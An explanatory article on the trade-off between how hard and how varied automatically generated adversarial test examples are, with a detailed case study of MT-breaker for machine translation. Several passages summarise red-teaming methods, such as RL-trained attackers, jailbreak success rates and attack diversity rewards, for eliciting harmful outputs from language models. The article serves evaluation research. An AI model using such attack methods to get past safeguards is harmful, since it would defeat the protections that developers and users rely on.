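# The trade-off between diversity and difficulty when generating adversarial examples

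## What hard and varied test examples are, and why both are wanted

Developers and researchers test AI models by looking for inputs on which the models fail. An input made or chosen to make a model fail is called an *adversarial example*. Writing these by hand is slow and expensive, so testers often use other programs, usually language models, that can write thousands of them in an hour. Testers want a collection of adversarial examples to be both difficult and diverse. Difficulty is how badly, or how often, the model fails on the examples. Diversity is how much the examples differ in wording, topic, strategy or the kind of failure they cause. However, the methods that optimize most strongly for difficulty tend to produce the same example repeatedly.

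A translation system might translate the English sentence "That name doesn't ring a bell" word for word into Spanish as "Ese nombre no toca una campana", which is about an actual bell. A Spanish speaker would say "Ese nombre no me suena". Both translations come from *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026), which collects 163 English sentences with a literal and a correct translation of each, across nine languages. Real systems make this mistake. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) checked nine systems, and the best of them, GPT-4, got 28% of the idioms wrong. That model is old, but *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), a test of matching idioms across languages, still finds that literal translation is the main error. *It's Not a Walk in the Park!* (2025) reports that the same kinds of system that translate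 idioms literally are mostly correct on news text, so testing only on news would miss this weakness.

The translation system here is the *target model*, the model whose failures the tester is looking for. The *generator* is whatever writes the test sentences. A *judge* (a person, a metric or another model) decides whether the target failed, or how badly. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), the generator writes test inputs, the target, a chatbot, answers them, and the judge picks out the inputs that drew an offensive reply. Safety testers call this red teaming and call the generator the attacker.

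Whether an example counts as difficult depends on the judge. Marmonier and colleagues tested 21 automatic judges on their sentence pairs. Most scored the literal translations above the correct ones, and only three reliably preferred the correct version. A generator guided by one of the other 18 would get little or no credit for finding the idiom problem, and would probably move on to something else. The choice of judge also affects results in safety testing. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that many automatic judges count any answer short of a refusal as a successful attack, even when the answer is harmless.

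Now suppose the generator finds the idiom "ring a bell" and writes a thousand sentences around it, such as "That face doesn't ring a bell" and "That street doesn't ring a bell." The target fails on every one. The test set is very difficult, but the developer learns no more from it than from the first sentence, because all thousand sentences trigger one *failure mode*, a kind of failure with a common cause. (People disagree about how finely to divide failure modes, and so about whether a thousand different idioms would be one or many.) Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to safety tests in *Jailbreak-Zero*. They argue that small changes to a prompt that already worked identify no new risk, so they count a new success only if its textual overlap with every earlier success stays under a threshold, which they set at one third.

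A test set can also fail in the opposite way, by being varied but too easy. Suppose it contains a thousand sentences about weather, contract law, football and soup, and the target translates every one perfectly. This set reveals no weakness. Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, add that if two models both score near the ceiling, nobody can tell which is better. Perez and colleagues still treat a result with no failures as evidence that the target is at low risk on the kind of input tested. That evidence doesn't extend to other kinds of input.

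### An older meaning of "adversarial example"

The term comes from image recognition, where it meant something narrower. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a photograph $x$ that a classifier $f$ labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change $r$ to its pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,$$

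with the pixel values staying in their normal range. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals to a person, and the network labelled them all "ostrich". This sense is still in use. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with a picture of a panda that the network gets wrong after a change no human eye would catch.

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018), who says he coined the term "adversarial example", prefers to define it more widely as any input that an attacker has deliberately designed to cause a mistake. This doesn't require a tiny change to an input, and his example is a phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a vision model tagged only as "material". He also points out that the attempt need not succeed. If adversarial examples had to cause mistakes by definition, the error rate on them would always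 be 100% and measuring it would be pointless.

The wider sense is the useful one for text because, as *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) observes, a reader can see any altered word or character. Rando and colleagues describe how the rules loosened as the field moved from image classifiers to language models. Attacks on image classifiers had to stay within a limit, such as 8 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel, while researchers who attack language models almost always allow any input.

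An attacker who can make only small changes to pixels gets one example close to each original photograph, so the set is about as varied as the photographs were. Without that limit, the variety has to come from somewhere else. The use of "adversarial" has not fully settled. Zouhar and colleagues keep the term for minimal edits, while *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues, 2026) applies it to whole rewritten passages.

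### How a generator produces examples

The simplest generator is a language model with a prompt. The tester describes the kind of text to write, or starts a list for the model to continue, and samples many times. The model picks each next word at random according to its probabilities, so one prompt produces many different texts. Perez and colleagues generated half a million distinct questions from a single opening line. A prompt without examples is called *zero-shot*, and one with a handful of examples, such as questions that have already made the target fail, is called *few-shot*.

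Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model itself. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as an example. It reads the temperature, switches the heater on or off, gets a reward if the room ends up comfortable, and adjusts its rule for choosing actions, called the *policy*, to get more reward. For a text generator, the policy is the language model, an action is a complete text, the *reward* is a score for that text, and the *update* changes the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring texts more likely.

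Zogaj and colleagues trained a generator this way to rewrite English sentences so that they translate badly. The generator writes several versions of each sentence. In the strongest setup, two translation systems translate each version, and a metric estimates the quality of the translations. The reward rises as the estimated quality falls, with smaller terms for grammar, length and staying close to the original meaning. Each update favours the versions that earn a higher reward than others of the same sentence. On the training sentences, average translation quality fell from 0.63 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the same model was only prompted for harder sentences, without this training, the average was 0.64.

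Reward is a blunt instrument, and trainers usually add a *KL penalty*, which holds the generator close to the model it started from. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.) The generator $\pi$ then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for a text $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each text by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose one text earns one point more than another. With $\beta = 1$ its odds against the other text improve by a factor of about 2.7; with $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000. That is why a weak penalty can let a few texts crowd out everything else.

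According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a policy trained without any penalty can collapse, meaning its output shrinks to a narrow set of high-scoring responses. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps declining without the penalty, and that if the starting model was reasonably good, the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy.

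Researchers mostly use *embeddings* to measure how different two texts are. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The embedding distance is one minus the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors' directions match. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) stresses that similarity scores depend on the embedding model's training. A large distance between two test examples does not guarantee that they expose different weaknesses, since a sentence about a wedding and one about a tax form may be far apart and the tested model may still fail on both because of the same idiom.

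### The trade-off

A *diversity guardrail* is any seed, reward, constraint or selection rule added to keep the examples varied. (A *seed* is a given text, topic or goal that one example must start from.) The trade-off is that, at a fixed budget, methods without a guardrail tend to produce harder but more repetitive examples than methods with one.

Perez and colleagues saw an early and rather extreme case of this trade-off. Their zero-shot questions drew an offensive reply 3.7% of the time. With reinforcement learning and the weakest KL penalty they tried, the rate passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Zogaj and colleagues saw repetition grow during a single training run. At step 2,000, the most common word pair in the rewrites appeared 30 times, about as often as the top pair in the original text. By step 3,500, the pair "high high" appeared 1,965 times, so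 they kept the earlier version.

Training an attacker to keep its output varied can also make it less successful. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) compares attackers trained identically except for the mechanism meant to keep their output varied. One mechanism, a term that rewards the generator for spreading its probabilities, raised the average embedding distance from 0.30 to 0.34. It also lowered the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempts that make the target fail, by about 10 points. The added variety seems not to justify that loss, since it was mostly new framings around the same underlying strategy. Zouhar and colleagues find the same trade-off in machine translation, and Hu and colleagues expect it to appear as targets become safer and the computing budget stays fixed.

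The trade-off between difficulty and diversity is a pattern in how search methods use their attempts, and it has exceptions. By definition, a set can be both hard and varied. If a target has a hundred separate weaknesses, a set with one bad failure from each would score well on both counts. *TROJail* (2025) added an explicit diversity reward to its attacker and got more diversity with a comparable success rate. Zouhar and colleagues found that a method with seeds beat one without them on diversity and, according to one of two automatic judges, on difficulty. A method that wastes many of its attempts has room to improve on both.

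How much the trade-off matters also depends on the budget. Perez and colleagues found 18,444 failures in half a million questions, even though the failure rate was only 3.7%. When attempts take little time or effort, a varied generator that mostly misses is acceptable. The trade-off becomes a problem when each attempt takes significant time or effort, for example because the target is slow or a human has to judge the answers.

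### Who needs both, and what they lose

Benchmark makers want to rank models. If their examples are too easy, every model scores near the top and the order is mostly noise. If the examples are hard but repetitive, the ranking reflects one weakness. On a test full of idioms, for example, a mediocre translation model that handles idioms well can beat a much better one. Zouhar and colleagues also warn against ranking other models on examples that a generator tailored to one target model, since the comparison favours any model that lacks the target's particular weaknesses.

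Safety testers want to know what could go wrong once the public has access to a model. Perez and colleagues want varied test cases for coverage, and difficult ones to stand in for users who are trying to cause harm. A tester who neglects difficulty may pass a model that a determined attacker breaks quickly. If the tests are too similar, they reveal a single flaw, and the developer fixes it but releases the model with the others. Neither can testers judge which flaws matter by counting failures, since Perez and colleagues caution that a failure seen only a few times in testing may be more common in real use.

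Some people also train models on adversarial examples, a practice as old as the term. Szegedy and colleagues mixed a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial images into the training data of a small digit recognizer and got its test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a comparable network with only a standard training safeguard. Examples the model already handles add little to training. Repetitive ones teach it to handle one pattern, so a thousand bell sentences would mostly teach a translation system when to use the verb *sonar*. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) criticize narrow sets of attack prompts for the same reason, and report that training on their own varied set made a model more resistant to attacks it had not been trained on. Hu and colleagues warn that a model that refuses more of the bad behaviours on a fixed list after training on that list may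 simply have memorized it.

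## A worked case: texts that are hard to translate

Machine translation is well suited to measuring the trade-off because automatic metrics can score thousands of translations on one scale. Zouhar and colleagues built MT-breaker, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a text so that a translation system translates it badly. They ran it with and without a diversity guardrail, alongside several simpler methods, and measured the difficulty and diversity of each set of texts. They released the study in September 2025 and published it at a workshop in Rabat in March 2026.

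### How the loop works

The design copies how machine translation practitioners look for weaknesses in a system. The team watched seven of them do this. All seven at some point took text from the internet and edited it by hand. After finding a small error, six of them kept changing the same text to provoke a bigger one. When a text produced no errors, they gave up after anywhere from one or two attempts to ten.

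MT-breaker turns this into a routine:

1. Take a seed, here a real English text.
2. The target system translates it.
3. The generator, a language model, reads every version and translation so far and writes a new version that should be harder to translate.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are ten rewrites.
5. The judge scores the translation of every version, and the version with the worst score becomes the test example.

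If $s_0$ is the seed, $s_1$ to $s_{10}$ are the rewrites, $t_k$ is the translation of $s_k$ and $Q$ is the judge's score, the method returns

$$s^* = \arg\min_{s_k,\; 0 \le k \le 10} Q(s_k, t_k).$$

The seed is one of the candidates, so if no rewrite scores worse, it stays unchanged. This seems to have happened to a passage about corporate crime among the paper's examples.

One run started from a pilot's remark, "Going back up tomorrow and we're doing stalls and slow flight." Its Czech translation scored 68.5 out of 100. The generator first added spins, and on its third try it replaced the slow flight with "some unusual attitudes", a flying term for dangerous angles of the aircraft. This third rewrite scored 51.5, the lowest in the run, so it was selected. When the target language was German, the generator worked "coffin corner", the narrow range of speeds at which a plane can still fly at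 great height, into the same remark.

### Eight methods compared

The seeds were 100 English texts, drawn at random from the 2024 test set of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. The target languages were Czech, German, Chinese, Vietnamese and Polish. The target systems were Google Translate and three Google language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3, which newer models have since overtaken. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the generator in the main experiment. Two judges scored the translations from 0 to 100: MetricX, a model trained on human ratings of translations, and a Gemini model prompted to list the errors and give a score.

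The simplest method, "seeds", uses the 100 texts as they are. The zero-shot method prompts the generator once for a hard text of about the same length. "Zero-shot with selection" prompts it ten times and keeps the text with the worst translation, and "zero-shot with history" includes the generator's earlier texts in the prompt so it can avoid repeating them. Seeded MT-breaker is the loop described above. In the seedless version, the generator writes the first text itself. Zouhar and colleagues also ran both versions with the judge's scores visible to the generator.

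In the table below, difficulty is 100 minus the average of the two judges' scores. Language models counted the topics and error types in each set and rated how natural the texts sounded.

| Method | Difficulty | Embedding diversity | Topics | Error types | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 11.5 | 0.33 | 247 | 23.50 | 92.9 |
| Zero-shot | 21.0 | 0.09 | 126 | 20.80 | 57.5 |
| Zero-shot with selection | 26.6 | 0.10 | 131 | 22.00 | 54.2 |
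| Zero-shot with history | 16.9 | 0.31 | 225 | 20.65 | 73.9 |
| MT-breaker, seedless | 48.4 | 0.16 | 148 | 22.95 | 29.8 |
| MT-breaker, seeded | 27.8 | 0.34 | 262 | 23.80 | 82.7 |
| MT-breaker, seedless, scores shown | 37.4 | 0.12 | 147 | 22.65 | 42.0 |
| MT-breaker, seeded, scores shown | 26.7 | 0.34 | 262 | 23.90 | 83.3 |

### What the guardrails cost

Seeding lowers the difficulty of MT-breaker's texts by 20.6 points, from 48.4 to 27.8, but raises their embedding diversity from 0.16 to 0.34, about the same as that of the original texts. Without seeds, the generator produces a rather narrow range of hard texts. The zero-shot examples in the paper include "It is what it is" more than once, along with two different passages about a "grizzled grackle", both full of words beginning with g.

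Showing the zero-shot generator its history raises embedding diversity from 0.09 to 0.31 and lowers difficulty by about 4 points, a much smaller drop than seeding causes in MT-breaker. The two drops are closer when measured against how much harder than the seeds the texts were to begin with. Zero-shot texts were only 9.5 points harder, and showing the history removed 43% of that margin. Seedless MT-breaker texts were 36.9 points harder, and seeding removed 56%.

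A guardrail that sacrifices little difficulty can still give worse results on a weak method than a guardrail that sacrifices more on a strong one. Seeded MT-breaker beats zero-shot with history on both difficulty and embedding diversity. It also beats zero-shot with selection, but only narrowly on difficulty, where the judges' scores conflict. The Gemini judge rated the seeded texts 6.4 points harder, while MetricX rated them 3.9 points easier. On these averages, only the seeded and seedless versions of MT-breaker, both without visible scores, belong on the Pareto front, the set of methods that no other method beats on one goal without losing on the other. The team did not try giving the seedless loop a history of its earlier texts, which would have tested whether that guardrail still works with a stronger search.

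The drop in difficulty from seeding also depends heavily on the generator. Zouhar and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other language models as generators. By the same calculation, seeding lowered difficulty by 5.4 points with Gemma 3, 8.2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The headline figure of 20.6 is the highest of the four. Seeded texts from Gemini 2.0 Flash reached a difficulty of 49.9, above even the seedless texts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and still scored slightly higher than the seeds on the paper's combined measure of diversity. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have strayed further from natural English, which the comparison of generators doesn't measure, so the results don't show that a better choice of generator removes the trade-off.

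### Why showing the scores did not help

Showing the generator how badly each translation scored made almost no difference when the loop used seeds, and made the loop perform 11 points worse when it didn't.

Zouhar and colleagues report that the average score per step in the seedless loop was the same whether or not the generator could see the scores, but the variance fell from 325 to 297 when it could. MT-breaker keeps only the worst-translated version, so a search with more varied results can find a harder text even if the average is the same. They suggest that a generator that sees the scores spends most of its ten steps on the best version so far, which may not lead to a harder one. Their prompt encouraged this by telling the generator to change at most 75% of that version.

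The fall in variance is too small to explain the gap by itself. Variances of 325 and 297 correspond to standard deviations of 18.0 and 17.2. If the ten scores in a run were independent and roughly normal, the lowest would fall about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, so the smaller variance would raise the lowest score by only a little over one point. The dead-end explanation could account for more of the gap, because successive edits of one text probably get similar scores, and ten similar attempts are less likely to include a very bad translation than ten varied ones.

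### Repetitive texts and repetitive failures

The seedless texts covered 148 topics and the seeded texts 262, but the number of error types was nearly the same (22.95 and 23.80). A generator that keeps returning to the same topics can apparently still cause many kinds of translation error. A tester who judges variety only by wording or topic might therefore discard useful examples.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The language model that labelled the errors chose from a list of 27 types, such as idioms, gender and omissions, and could add its own. The figure appears to count how many types occur anywhere in a set. If so, a type that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs ninety times, and almost any set of 100 texts will contain nearly all the listed types. The seeds scored 23.50 even though the systems translated them well, and the zero-shot texts, which were the most repetitive,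 scored 20.80.

The mix of error types did change. Professional annotators later marked the errors in some of these translations, and mistranslation made up 18.5% of the errors on the seeds but 28% to 33% on the three generated sets they checked. So the texts can be more repetitive than the failures, but these counts aren't enough to determine how much more.

### How much of the extra difficulty is real

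The same two judges chose the worst version of each text and then supplied the difficulty figures, so a score that is mistakenly low can affect both the selection and the reported difficulty. In the Czech run about the pilot, the last five versions were the same sentence. Three of them also had identical translations, which the Gemini judge scored 70, 62 and 60. Choosing the worst of eleven scores will sometimes select a version only because the judge happened to score it low that time. Zouhar and colleagues included zero-shot with selection partly to make the comparison fair on this point, and selection alone added 5.6 points to the zero-shot texts.

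In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) avoided the circularity by searching with one metric and reporting others. Their method swaps words in a text to lower its predicted translation quality, but pursuing difficulty alone produced nonsense. Even after they added a stage to restore fluency, human raters scored the texts 2.8 out of 5 for plausibility, compared with 4.4 for the originals. Ratings of translation quality fell much less, from 3.8 to 3.4.

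MT-breaker has a similar problem when it runs without seeds. Its seedless texts scored 29.8 for naturalness, against 82.7 for the seeded ones. Even the 82.7 may be too high, because a language model assigned it. Zogaj and colleagues later trained a model to write hard versions directly. A language model rated their rewrites 87 for naturalness and the originals 82, but human raters gave the rewrites 60 and the originals 67.

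Zouhar and colleagues checked their results with people. They paid professional translators to translate the texts written against Gemini 2.5 Flash for Czech and German. Professional annotators then marked errors in both the human translations and Gemini's, which yields an error-based score, and gave each translation an overall score. The table shows the scores for Gemini's translations, where lower scores mean harder texts, and the share of texts that the human translators left untranslated.

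| Method | Automatic judges | Human, error-based | Human, overall | Left untranslated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 89.8 | 93.8 | 68.0 | 0.5% |
| Zero-shot with selection | 75.9 | 89.1 | 64.9 | 4.0% |
| MT-breaker, seedless | 52.1 | 81.1 | 54.9 | 28.5% |
| MT-breaker, seeded | 76.0 | 86.8 | 65.3 | 1.5% |

People also found the seedless texts hardest, so the extra difficulty is not just an artifact of the metrics. The gap between seeded and seedless texts was 24 points on the automatic scores, but only 5.8 and 10.4 points on the human scores. Because the scales differ, the ratio between these gaps does not measure how much of the difficulty is real. The seeded texts were 7.0 points harder than the seeds on the error-based score and only 2.7 points harder overall.

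The untranslated texts are a bigger worry. Translators left an average of 28.5% of the seedless texts untranslated, but the share was 4% in Czech and 53% in German. Each language had its own set of texts, so the German set may have been more contrived, or the German translators may have been stricter. The human scores exclude the untranslated texts, so for German they cover only the more manageable half. Even for that half, the automatic judges' average scores were far apart, at 27.1 from the Gemini judge and 77.7 from MetricX.

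The Czech results look more like a real weakness of the machine translator. Human translations of the seedless texts scored 91.0 on the error-based measure and Gemini's scored 72.4, although the overall scores were much closer, at 56.3 and 51.9. Across both languages, Zouhar and colleagues saw little difference between human and machine translations and concluded that the texts are hard for people too. They suggest, plausibly, that the generator may be imitating internet writing about difficult translation, most of which concerns human translators.

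A text that professionals can't translate either is a poor test of a machine. In *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) therefore collected hard examples from people and accepted one only if a human translation passed its checks and at least eight of ten automatic translations failed. In one of their examples, every system shown translates "nurses" into Czech as women, although the sentence says that the two nurses share a men's world record. The paper describes machine-generated test sets, including MT-breaker's, as often unnatural. Its results also suggest that automatic scoring misses a lot of real difficulty. Across the benchmark, MetricX scored Google Translate's output at 82.8 and the human translations at 78.9, whereas human annotators, who rated only a sample, gave Google Translate 39.4 and the human translations 81.4.

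### Whether the difficulty carries over

MT-breaker writes each text against one system and one language, so its texts might be hard only there. Zouhar and colleagues tested them on the other systems and the other languages. Averaging the scores in their tables gives these difficulties:

| Method | Same system and language | Other systems | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-breaker, seedless | 46.1 | 34.6 | 34.9 |
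| MT-breaker, seeded | 25.5 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Zero-shot with selection | 24.4 | 23.0 | 23.5 |
| Seeds | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

(The generated sets come out about two points easier in the first column than in the main results. Fresh scoring may be the reason, since an example that someone picks for its worst score will usually do better the second time.)

When a different system translated them, seedless texts kept about two thirds of their advantage in difficulty over the seeds, and seeded texts kept a little under 60%. Zero-shot texts kept nearly 90%, presumably because they were generated without access to the target system's translations and so could not be tailored to them. As a result, seeded MT-breaker loses its small lead in difficulty over zero-shot with selection when the texts are used on a different system, though its texts are still far more varied. For translation in the opposite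 direction, into English, the seedless texts were again the hardest.

The team also tried writing texts against all four systems at once, picking the version with the worst average score. For each system, these texts were harder than those written against any one of the other three, though texts written against that system alone were sometimes harder still. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that this variant finds more general difficulty, because its texts were also harder for o4-mini, an OpenAI model not used in writing them. The figures clearly support this only for the zero-shot texts. Among the seedless texts, those written against Gemini 2.5 Flash alone were harder for o4-mini than those written against all four systems (24.8 compared with 23.5).

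Because much of the difficulty is specific to the system a text was written against, Zouhar and colleagues recommend two uses for MT-breaker. A developer can run it against a single system and work on the weaknesses it finds. Someone comparing two systems can run it against each separately and compare their worst-case scores. On the seeds, Gemma 3 and the two Gemini models were within 0.7 points of each other. On seedless texts written against each one, the gap between the best and the worst grew to 4.4 points. The wider gap helps to rank them only if the noise in the scores doesn't grow at the same rate.

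They recommend the seedless version for users who care only about difficulty, and the seeded version for users who want harder texts that stay as varied as an existing dataset. The German translators left many of the seedless texts untranslated, so anyone who chooses that version should probably have a person read the texts before using them.

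## Measuring difficulty and diversity

### Difficulty as a score or a rate

MT-breaker measures difficulty with an inverted quality score, which is 100 minus the judges' average rating. When the judge only decides whether the target failed, testers use the *failure rate*, the share of examples on which the target failed. The two measures can give different results. If half the translations score 100 and the other half score 0, the inverted score is 50, the same as if every translation scored 50. The failure rate depends on the judge's threshold for failure, and it counts a clumsy translation and a disastrous one the same if both fall below that threshold.

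Safety testers usually start from a list of goals, each a harmful request that the target should refuse, and let the attacker make several attempts at each. ASR@1 is the share of goals on which a single attempt succeeds. ASR@k is the share with at least one success in $k$ attempts. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{ASR@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

For an attacker that succeeds 20% of the time, ASR@8 is $1-0.8^8$, or 83%.

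A success rate therefore means little without its $k$. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a paper that reported 89% for its own attack, with 392 sampled answers per goal, and 31% for a rival, with one. An attack that works 1% of the time would reach 98% with 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old model, and sampled 50 answers to each. For 83% of the requests, the judge marked at least one answer as harmful. An earlier study, with a different judge, had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model.

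The formula also assumes that every goal is equally hard. If two goals out of ten always succeed and the other eight never do, ASR@1 and ASR@8 are both 20%. In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues made the target's answers more random. At most settings, the average single-attempt success rate stayed near 20%, but the success rate over 49 attempts rose because more goals went from practically no chance of success to a small one. Readers can't infer this change from the average, so testers should publish the success rate for each goal.

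Near-identical attempts cause the same problem. If eight attempts are rewordings of one prompt, they will mostly succeed or fail together, so the last seven add little. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated trials, the 83% above falls to 73% if the correlation between attempts is 0.1, 44% if it is 0.5, and 20% if the attempts are effectively copies.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a correction from survey statistics to whole test sets. If $n$ prompts come in families of $m$ similar ones, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family, the set carries about as much information as

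$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent prompts. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand prompts are worth about 294. A thousand "ring a bell" sentences, with a correlation near 1, are worth about one. (Kaur treats the formula as an approximation, and recommends the beta-binomial for anything precise.) The same goes for an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply. By Kaur's count that is one trial.

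### Hard for one model or for models in general

An example can be hard for the target model but easier for others, as MT-breaker's texts tended to be. Difficulty for one target is that model's average failure rate or inverted score on the set. General difficulty is the same measure averaged over many models, preferably ones the generator never queried.

An attack that is difficult for every model isn't always useful. Kaur considers an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the attack instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, one failure would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The success rate against unsafe models is 90% in both cases, so a tester can't use that rate alone to tell which attack gives better evidence.

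### Difficulty that isn't real

Some measured difficulty comes from the judge. Let $\alpha$ be the target's true failure rate, $t$ the share of real failures that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is

$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets that both fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, only because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two targets. Those figures imply $t=0.9$ and $f=0.3$ for the first target, and $t=0.76$ and $f=0.16$ for the second. A tester who has estimated $t$ and $f$ from a hand-checked sample can recover the true rate by subtracting $f$ from the measured rate and dividing by $t-f$. This correction matters most when failures are rare. If a target really fails 1%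 of the time and the judge has $t=0.9$ and $f=0.05$, the measured rate will be 5.9%, and about five in six of the reported failures will be false.

A search can also select examples that the judge scores wrongly, as in MT-breaker. A generator may even learn to fool only the metric it was trained on, so a second judge that was not used in the search should check the results.

The examples may also be invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities in a published test set. They found that answering would clearly break the provider's policy in one case, arguably break it in seven and not break it in two, so a target that answers those two hasn't failed.

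Ambiguity has a similar effect. In *InfoSynth*, Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate Python problems from an existing set, MBPP. Some problems left out details that a solver could not guess, such as what to return for an empty list. Before the team added these details, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 67% of the original problems and 58% of the new ones. Afterwards it solved 70% of both, so all the extra difficulty for o4-mini had apparently come from the missing details. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, scored 18 points lower on the new problems before the change and still scored 15 points lower after it, so for that model most of the extra difficulty was real.

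### Distances between texts

The usual measure of diversity is the mean pairwise embedding distance. For $n$ texts with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_n$ it is

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr).$$

A serious weakness of mean pairwise distance is that it can score a set of duplicates above a more varied set. A set with fifty copies each of two unrelated sentences, at distance 1 from each other, has a mean of about 0.51. A set of a hundred different texts, each at distance 0.4 from every other, has a mean of only 0.4. The mean distance from each text to its *nearest* other text avoids this problem, since it is 0 for the first set and 0.4 for the second. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) reports both measures.

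Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures. They built sequences of 10,000-item datasets in which only one thing changed: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how different the categories were. They then checked whether each measure moved in the right direction. Several measures beat the mean pairwise distance on all three tests. Graph Entropy, which summarizes a network built from the embeddings, performed best overall. However, the real texts were grouped by Wikipedia topic rather than by failure mode.

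Other measures compare the words directly. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the rest of the set as the references:

$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{BLEU}\bigl(y_i,\{y_j\}_{j\ne i}\bigr).$$

High self-BLEU means low diversity. The chrF score compares sequences of characters, so "bell" and "bells" still largely match. If $P$ is the share of the first text's sequences that occur in the second, and $R$ is the share of the second's that occur in the first, then

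$$\text{chrF} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2P+R},$$

usually with $\beta=2$. One minus the average chrF over all pairs gives a diversity score.

Length distorts measures of this kind, including the simpler Distinct-n, which divides the number of different $n$-word sequences by the total number. Distinct-n falls as texts get longer because common phrases recur. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) also reports a version that divides by the number of different sequences expected at that length. For general use, *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends three scores that overlap little: self-BLEU, the repetition of long word sequences, and how far a standard compression program can shrink the text.

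### Counting kinds of failure

Testers can also sort examples into kinds, such as topics or error types, and count the kinds. If they have listed the possible kinds in advance, for example as cells in a grid of topics and strategies, the natural measure is coverage, the share of cells with at least one success. A ten-by-ten grid with successes in 60 cells has 60% coverage.

These counts ignore how the examples are spread. A set with 80% of its failures in one mode and 5% in each of four others has five modes, but most of it is repetition. The *effective number* of modes allows for this. If $p_i$ is the share of failures in mode $i$,

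$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr),$$

which is the exponential of the entropy. For the shares above, the entropy is $0.179+4\times0.150=0.778$, and $e^{0.778}$ is about 2.2. The set is as varied as one with 2.2 equally common modes. If the five modes had 20% each, the effective number would be exactly five.

The measure comes from ecology, where the modes are species. *The Vendi Score* (2022) adapts it to data without categories by dividing the matrix of similarities between the $n$ examples by $n$ and taking the entropy of its eigenvalues. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) interprets the score as the number of completely dissimilar samples that would be equally diverse. The two sentences copied fifty times score 2 and the hundred different texts score about 12, so the Vendi score ranks the two sets correctly, unlike the mean distance.

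Garg and colleagues apply entropy to the embeddings themselves. They treat a dataset as a sample from a probability distribution $p$ over the embedding space, and define

$$\text{Diversity} = -\int p(x)\log p(x)\,dx, \qquad \text{Novelty} = \int q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx.$$

Diversity is high when the examples spread out evenly. Novelty is the KL divergence of a new dataset $q$ from an existing one $p$, and it is high when the new examples lie where the old set has few. Nobody knows the true distributions, so the team estimates both quantities from the distance between each example and its $k$-th nearest neighbour. For diversity the estimate is

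$$h = C + \frac{d}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\rho_k(i),$$

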